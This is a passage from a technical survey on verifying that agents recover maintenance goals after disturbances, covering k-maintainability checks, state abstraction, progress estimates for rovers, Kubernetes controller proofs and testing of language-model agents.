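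The saving requires all the agent's goals to be of this type. If "be at the rock" is a reactive maintenance goal, the rover has to return to the rock every time it leaves. If the rover only needs to visit once, the state must record whether it has done so, and recording this for ten rocks again multiplies the number of states by up to 1,024.

The answer also depends on whether the designer includes the rover in the group named in the formula. If the rover is in the group, the formula is true when at least one way of following its plans works, so the rover may still choose an applicable plan that fails. To cover every choice, the designer has to leave the rover out of the group but still list its plans and goals. The formula must then hold however the rover follows them.

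A positive answer is weaker than a k-maintaining control in one respect. All agents in BDI-ATLES move at the same time, so weather modeled as another agent gets only one move for each of the rover's, rather than any number. Yadav and Sardina also assume that every agent sees the whole state and that each plan is a single action.

### Estimating how complete a maintenance goal is

When an agent has to choose between a repair and other work, it helps to know how far the repair has progressed. The agent may also want to know how much longer the condition will matter. Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith (2015), in *Estimating the Progress of Maintenance Goals*, define a measure for each:

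- **Recovery completeness** is the progress of the current repair. It drops to 0 percent when the condition fails and returns to 100 percent when the agent has restored it.
- **Permanent completeness** is the progress towards the point where the agent can drop the goal.

In one example, a rover must keep its battery above 30 percent until it has explored a rock and a canyon. Once it has explored the rock, 50 percent of the goal is permanently complete. The rover then finds four targets in the canyon, so it has explored one of five places and the figure falls to 20 percent. Because it has already had to recharge once and much of the work remains, it may decide to drive more slowly.

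The 2022 article measures recovery completeness with the same methods it uses for achievement goals. One method divides the amount of a resource the agent has used by the sum of that amount and the amount it still needs. Because the agent may have several plans to choose from, the method calculates one figure using the least it may still need and another using the most. If a repair has used 80 units and needs between 20 and 70 more, it is between 53 and 80 percent complete. If there are several resources, the method averages their figures. Another method counts how many of the intended effects the agent has already achieved.

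The estimates can fall even when nothing has gone wrong. In one run, the more favorable estimate of the rover's exploration of the region was 88.6 percent. It fell to 58.3 percent after the rover decided to use its drill, a resource it had not used so far, on the last target.

The agent can also use the estimates to anticipate conflicts between maintenance goals. Suppose the rover needs free memory to recharge, but its measurements fill that memory. Harland and colleagues add a second maintenance goal of keeping enough memory free whenever the battery is below 50 percent. If memory runs short, the rover suspends its exploration and may recharge before the battery falls to 30 percent.

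These figures are less reliable than the counts in k-CONTROL, which allow for the worst outcome of every action. The upper estimate of the resources still needed assumes that every plan succeeds, and Harland and colleagues do not model failures or interactions between goals.

The difference matters when an agent uses an estimate to justify a breach. In another example from Harland and colleagues, the rover has one measurement left and predicts that its battery will fall no lower than 27 percent while it finishes. They suggest that it may finish the measurement before recharging, though they leave open how an agent should rank its goals. The designer chose the 30 percent minimum because it is enough to get back to base, so the exception is safe only if 27 percent is also enough from where the rover is. The agent can check this with the recoverable set but not with the progress estimate.

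## Checking an agent that is already built

Many agents already have their rules when someone asks whether they recover, because a programmer wrote the rules by hand or the agent came as a finished product. The task is then to decide whether the given control k-maintains the condition. Baral and colleagues note that their definition can be used directly as the test.

### Following the control from every state

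If the states can be listed, the check has three steps:

1. Compute the closure of S under the control and the events. For each new state, record the change that first led to it.
2. Mark every state in E with 0. In rounds 1 to k, mark each unmarked state in which the control has an action whose possible outcomes all have marks from earlier rounds.
3. If every state in the closure has a mark, the control k-maintains the condition. Otherwise, report an unmarked state, the route by which the system gets there, and an undisturbed run from it that misses E.

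A state's mark is the number of undisturbed steps the control needs from that state in the worst case, so the largest mark is the smallest k that the control achieves. If the rounds continue until no new marks appear, any state still unmarked fails for every k. The running time is proportional to the number of transitions in the closure.

Suppose a programmer copies K_b for the two buffers but leaves out the case where buffer 2 is full and buffer 1 is not empty. This faulty control moves an object if buffer 2 has room and processes one only if buffer 1 is empty. Its closure still contains all 16 states.

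| Mark | States |
|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2), (0, 3) |
| 1 | (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2) |
| 2 | (2, 0), (2, 1) |
| 3 | (3, 0) |
| none | (1, 3), (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 1), (3, 2), (3, 3) |

The unmarked states are those with four or more objects in the system. The shortest route to one of them takes five changes, (0, 0), (1, 0)\*, (2, 0)\*, (3, 0)\*, (2, 1), (3, 1)\*, where asterisks again mark insertions. If nothing disturbs the system after that, it moves from (3, 1) to (2, 2) and then to (1, 3), where the control has no action. From this report, the programmer can see which rule is missing. With that rule restored, every state gets a mark, and the largest mark is 6.

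The same check can cover several controls at once. Baral and colleagues also define non-deterministic controls, which let the agent choose between actions in a state. To check one, we consider every action it allows. For example, k-CONTROL can return eight controls for the buffers, which differ in three states. If we allow both actions in those states, a single check with k = 6 covers all eight controls.

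If a few variables describe each state, the closure may be too large to list. Saribatur, Baral and Eiter (2017) prove in *Reactive Maintenance Policies over Equalized States in Dynamic Environments* that the check is then PSPACE-complete. A program can look for a failure by following one run at a time and storing little more than the current state, but this may take exponential time. Constructing a control is harder than checking one.

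### Merging states that look alike to the policy

A policy usually ignores much of the information in a state. Saribatur and Eiter (2016), in *Reactive Policies with Planning for Action Languages*, use this to shrink the system before checking it. In one of their examples, a policy puts blocks on a table and then builds a single stack, ignoring their labels. States with the same number of stacks of each height can therefore be merged. With four blocks, this reduces 73 arrangements to five merged states, one of which combines the 24 arrangements that have a single block and a stack of three.

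The merged system has a transition from one merged state to another if some member of the first leads to some member of the second. It can therefore do everything that the original system can do, and possibly more. The check on the merged system uses the same steps as before, but it can pass a control that fails (a false assurance) or reject one that works (a false alarm).

Merging states can make a faulty control pass the check, as the buffer example shows. Suppose we merge all states with the same number of objects in buffer 1. This leaves four merged states. In each of the three where buffer 1 is not empty, some member has a move that lowers the number by one, so the control passes the check with a bound of three steps. But the agent is stuck in (1, 3). The check misses this because (1, 3) is merged with (1, 2), where the agent can move.

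Saribatur and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the policy to return the same output in states that are merged together. The faulty control moves an object in (1, 2) and does nothing in (1, 3), so those two states cannot be merged.

The verdict also depends on when a merged state counts as good. Saribatur and colleagues count it as good only if all its members satisfy the goal. They prove that, with both rules in place, a policy that k-maintains the goal in the merged system also does so in the original system. In an earlier project report, *Reactive Policies in Dynamic Environments for Action Languages*, Saribatur counted a merged state as good if at least one member was. Under that rule, if we merged (0, 0) with (1, 0), buffer 1 would count as empty even when it held an object. The report therefore needs an extra condition on the merging, called appropriateness, to rule out false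 assurances.

### False alarms

Merging as many states as these rules allow often produces false alarms. K_b looks only at whether buffer 1 is empty and whether buffer 2 is empty or full, so the 16 buffer states shrink to four:

- both buffers are empty;
- only buffer 1 is empty;
- buffer 1 is occupied and buffer 2 has room;
- buffer 1 is occupied and buffer 2 is full.

Before and after a move from (3, 0) to (2, 1), buffer 1 is occupied and buffer 2 has room, so in the merged system the move leads from a state to itself. The check then finds a run that repeats this move forever and reports that K_b fails for every k. The original system has no such run, because each move takes an object out of buffer 1.

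To remove the alarm, we can also record how many objects buffer 1 holds. This gives eight merged states, one for each combination of buffer 1's count, from zero to three, and whether buffer 2 is full. Buffer 1 is empty in two of them. From three objects and a full buffer 2, the agent alternates between processing and moving until buffer 1 is empty, which takes six steps, so the merged check gives exactly the right k. The saving increases with capacity. Two buffers that can each hold 100 objects have 10,201 states but only 202 merged ones, and the check returns k = 200.

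In 2016, Saribatur and Eiter gave a general condition that prevents false alarms. A merging is proper if, whenever one merged state leads to another, every member of the second has a predecessor in the first. We can then trace any run of the merged system backwards, member by member, to a run of the original system. Saribatur and colleagues use this to prove that a proper merging causes no false alarms about k-maintenance.

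Their theorem also requires that no merged state contain both good and bad states. Suppose the ring from the section on what recovery leaves unprotected has only two states, one of which is in E. The agent moves from each to the other, so its control 1-maintains E. If we merge the two, the merged state leads to itself and each member has a predecessor, so the merging is proper. But the merged state doesn't count as good, because one of its members is not in E, so the check reports a failure for every k.

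Properness is not necessary either, since the verdict is exact for the eight merged buffer states, which violate it. A move can lead from "three objects, room in buffer 2" to "two objects, room in buffer 2", although no move leads to (2, 0).

### Events the agent cannot see

Outside events often happen where the agent isn't looking. Saribatur illustrates this with a grid of two rows and three columns. The agent starts at the top left and has to reach the top right. A sliding door between the second and third columns blocks one row and may move to the other at any time. The agent moves right if it can, otherwise changes rows, and stops when it reaches the goal.

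If the door stays still, the longest route takes four steps (right, down, right, up), so the policy 4-maintains the goal. If the door keeps moving into the agent's row, the agent goes up and down forever, which the definition permits.

The agent can see the door only from the middle column, so elsewhere we can merge states that differ only in the door's position. This reduces the ten reachable states to seven. A door movement that the agent can't see becomes a dummy event that leaves the merged state unchanged. In the merged system, a step into the middle column has two possible outcomes, with the way blocked or free. The check covers both, and four steps are again enough.

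In the supermarket example, this kind of merging is too coarse. An agent walks along the ends of parallel aisles looking for a person, and goes towards them if it sees them. If the merged state records only what the agent currently sees, it omits that the aisles behind the agent were empty. The merged system then contains a run in which the agent walks round and round while the person is always in some aisle it can't see, even if nobody has moved. Because of this run, the check would wrongly report a failure for every k.

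Saribatur and colleagues therefore attach a second set of states to each merged state: the places where the person may be, given what has happened so far. If the person stands still, every aisle the agent has passed drops out of the set. If the person has moved, the set also includes the places they could have reached. For this purpose, the merged system only has to record whether the person moved, so all the person's possible movements can become a single event. In a supermarket of 5 × 9 cells, the check confirms that the policy 9-maintains finding the person.

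Unlike the controls of Baral and colleagues, their policies may return a plan of several actions, and the agent and its environment may act at the same time. The agent chooses again when it finishes its plan, when an event makes the rest of the plan impossible, or when it sees a way to reach the goal. Their definition of k counts these decisions, so a designer who needs the length of the quiet period has to add up the actions between them. If every plan has one action and the agent and environment never act at the same time, the definition reduces to the original one.

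### Testing whether an alarm is real

Sometimes any merging that makes a problem small enough to check also produces false alarms. Saribatur and Eiter (2018), in *Towards Abstraction in ASP with an Application on Reasoning about Agent Policies*, accept this and test whether each alarm is real. Answer set programming (ASP) is the rule-based method that Baral and colleagues used in their experiments. In Saribatur and Eiter's example, a robot searches for a missing person on an n × n grid and always goes to the farthest point it can see. The environment doesn't change, but the robot doesn't know where the obstacles are.

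Any cell may contain an obstacle, so an n × n grid has more than 2^(n × n) possible states. A direct search for a failing run ran out of time or memory on large grids, such as n = 64. Saribatur and Eiter instead divide the grid into four regions and record only which region the robot is in. The check then finds a run in which the robot moves within the north-west, crosses to the north-east and keeps moving there without finding the person.

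They next look for a run on the full grid that matches this one and find none, because in the second region the policy would send the robot back to the north-west. The merged system leaves out the distances that the policy depends on. When they add back whether a point is at least half the grid's width away, the false alarm disappears.

This gives a loop: merge, look for a failure, test whether it is real, and add detail if it isn't. The loop ends when a failure is real or none remains. In their preliminary trials, finding and testing one candidate was faster than searching the full problem, but in the worst case the program has to go through every false alarm before it reaches a real failure. They still chose the added details by hand at that stage.

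The loop also needs a safeguard against false assurances. Saribatur and Eiter state that finding no failures in the merged system is conclusive if the policy can always continue and no merged state combines goal states with non-goal states. The faulty buffer control breaks the first requirement because it stops in (1, 3).

### Eventually stable reconciliation

The checks so far apply to a model of an agent. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Anvil*, prove a recovery property for running software in Kubernetes, a system that manages programs on clusters of computers. Kubernetes relies on controllers, programs that each compare the state of the cluster with what a user has requested and correct any difference. This is a maintenance goal in which the user can change the condition at any time.

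One of their examples is a controller that sets up ZooKeeper, a coordination service. It has to create a network service, a configuration and then a set of three servers. The faulty version creates the first two only if the network service does not exist yet. If the controller crashes after creating the network service but before creating the configuration, it finds the service when it restarts, skips the configuration and goes on to the servers. It can repeat its check forever without creating the configuration. Like the missing buffer rule, this mistake causes a failure only when an event comes at the wrong moment.

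Sun and colleagues call the property that excludes such mistakes eventually stable reconciliation. For every description d, it requires:

always (if *always desire(d)*, then *eventually always match(d)*)

Here *desire(d)* is true while d is the current request, and *match(d)* is true while the cluster matches that request. The formula means that if the request stops changing, the controller brings the cluster to the requested state and keeps it there. The outer "always" means this holds from every point of a run, whatever happened before.

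For the buffers, the property requires that if insertions stop for good, buffer 1 becomes empty and stays empty. K_b satisfies this, but an agent that moves a single object back and forth between the buffers does not, even though it 1-maintains the condition that buffer 1 is empty.

| | k-maintainability | Eventually stable reconciliation |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | a fixed set E | whatever the user currently requests |
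| What has to stop | all exogenous events, for k steps | changes to the request, for good; faults also stop eventually |
| Time allowed | k steps | any finite time |
| After recovery | the agent may leave E again | the cluster has to stay in the requested state |
| Who may act during recovery | only the agent | the controller and the components it depends on |
| Where recovery must be possible | every state in the closure | every state of every run |

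The requirement that the request stop changing forever is weaker than it looks because, as Sun and colleagues point out, a controller can't know whether the request will change again. It therefore has to do its work whenever the request stays the same for long enough. The formula doesn't define how long that is, but Baral and colleagues' k does.

In a finite system where only the agent acts during recovery, if the condition always returns and lasts once events stop, no undisturbed run can loop or get stuck outside E, so the control maintains E for some k. The converse holds if the control's own actions never lead out of E. In Anvil's model, though, a crashed controller may stay offline for any number of steps before it restarts, so no fixed k could be proved.

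The two definitions differ most in who may act during recovery. A Kubernetes controller starts servers by writing a request, which the network delivers and other controllers carry out. If we counted the steps taken by the network and the other controllers as exogenous events, the controller would be stuck after sending its request, like a buffer agent that has to wait for a delivery. Sun and colleagues assume instead that any step that remains possible eventually happens. To express this case as k-maintainability, a designer would have to count the network and the other controllers as part of the agent.

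Some of these components can also interfere with the ZooKeeper controller. For example, the built-in controller that runs sets of servers keeps writing status reports into the same record that the ZooKeeper controller has to change. When both write at once, only one succeeds, so the ZooKeeper controller's write might fail every time. The proof assumes that the status reports eventually pause long enough for the ZooKeeper controller to make its change.

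The check also needs an assumption about faults. If a controller may crash at every step, it might never finish, and if it may crash only once, the guarantee is weak. Sun and colleagues allow any number of crashes and failed requests, provided that they eventually stop. Because the model ensures that these disturbances end, the formula doesn't need the marks that Baral and colleagues put on states.

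*KUBEDIRECT* (2026), which describes a faster way for a chain of Kubernetes controllers to pass messages to one another, comes closer to a window of k steps. Its guarantee of convergence assumes that the whole chain is connected infinitely often, each time for long enough to complete one round of messages. Failures may therefore continue forever, provided that long enough gaps between them also keep occurring. The assumption doesn't specify a number of steps, but the paper calls it reasonable because messages take only milliseconds.

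### What the proofs cover

Sun and colleagues first prove that, if the environment is stable, the controller makes progress towards the requested state from any state that earlier work and faults may have left behind. They then prove that the environment eventually becomes stable. The first proof corresponds to checking recovery from every state in the closure, but it uses logical argument instead of listing the states, so it also works for clusters of any size.

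To connect the proof to the program, the developer writes the controller as a series of small steps, each making at most one outside request, and proves that every step of the program matches a step of the model. Sun and colleagues did this for three controllers, which manage ZooKeeper, the messaging system RabbitMQ and the log collector FluentBit. They report that these perform competitively with widely used, unverified controllers. The proofs are 4.5 to 7.4 times as long as the code, and writing them exposed serious bugs in early versions and in the existing controllers the team used as references.

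Like the buffer check, the proofs cover only the events in their model. Sun and colleagues also assume that the description of the Kubernetes interface, the proof checker, the compiler and the operating system are correct.

*Kivi* (2023) checks Kubernetes controllers without a hand-written proof. It represents the controllers and events as processes, and the model checker SPIN searches every order in which they can act. It examines the controllers' high-level logic, so it can miss a mistake that exists only in the source code. The number of states SPIN must search also grows quickly with the size of the cluster.

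### Testing the running program

Testing examines the actual program, but only on some of its possible runs. *Automatic Reliability Testing For Cluster Management Controllers* (2022) presents Sieve, a tool that interferes with a controller's view of the cluster in ways the controller should tolerate. Sieve compares how the cluster's state changes with and without the interference. It found 46 serious bugs in ten popular controllers, of which developers had confirmed 35 and fixed 22. Only 3.5 percent of its reports were false positives.

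Sun and colleagues report that Sieve and another testing tool found 70 bugs in 16 controllers that kept the cluster from ever reaching the requested state. These recovery failures made up 69 percent of all the bugs the tools detected. A proof of eventually stable reconciliation would rule out all 70.

A test can find only the failures that its disturbances can trigger. Suppose a tester starts the faulty buffer control with both buffers empty, inserts up to three objects at random moments and waits for buffer 1 to become empty. The control passes every time, because it fails only when four objects are in the system at once. A fourth object can stop the agent permanently. After 1,000 successes, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent, but only for trials of this kind. The tester would notice the gap by recording which states the trials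 visited, because they would include none of the six unmarked states.

Agents built on language models are harder to check than the buffer control because nobody can read their rules. Such an agent chooses each action by giving a model a text of instructions, observations and earlier actions, and the model's output may differ each time. In a system as small as the buffer, a tester can reconstruct the control by putting the agent in each of the 16 states many times and recording every action it takes. The result is a non-deterministic control, which the check above can handle, but it may be missing rare actions. An action that the agent takes 1 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in 100 trials and about a 5 percent chance of not appearing in 300.

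This reconstruction assumes that the agent's action depends only on the current state. If the agent can read its earlier actions, it may act differently in two identical buffer states, so the text it reads is part of its state and the number of states grows with every step. The tester can limit this by giving the agent a new text at each decision that contains only the current state. Kubernetes controllers similarly have to act correctly from any current state without having seen how it came about.

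For agents that keep their history, the tester has to judge whole runs. The log should mark outside events so that the tester can find the longest recovery that no outside event interrupted. A score based only on whether the condition holds at the end of each run would not show how long recovery took. An agent that did nothing could also score well if an outside event restored the condition, so the tester should run an idle agent through the same trials for comparison.
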